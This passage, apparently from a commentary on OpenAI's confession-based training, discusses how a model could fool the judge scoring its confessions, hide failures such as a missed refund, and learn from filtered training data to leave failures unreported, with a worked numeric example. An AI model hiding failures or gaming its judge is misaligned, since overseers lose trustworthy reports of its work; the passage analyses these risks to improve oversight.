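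A model might also learn to fool the judge that scores its confessions. OpenAI concedes that the judge is imperfect but argues that telling the truth is easier than making up an elaborate lie. That is plausible when an agent can tell that it skipped a check, but it can't confess an error it hasn't detected, such as a refund that failed to go through. Confessions also reveal faults without preventing them, so someone still has to follow up on the missing refund and fix the reward that encouraged the agent to hide it.

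Removing confessed failures from the training set can also teach the agent not to confess. Suppose customers approve of 100 attempts, 30 of which failed, and the agent confesses to 20 of those failures. Dropping those 20 attempts leaves 70 successes and 10 failures. The agent confessed to none of the remaining failures, so an agent that imitates these examples learns to leave failures unreported. The developer can avoid this by dropping the failed work but keeping the 20 confessions as examples of how to report a failure.
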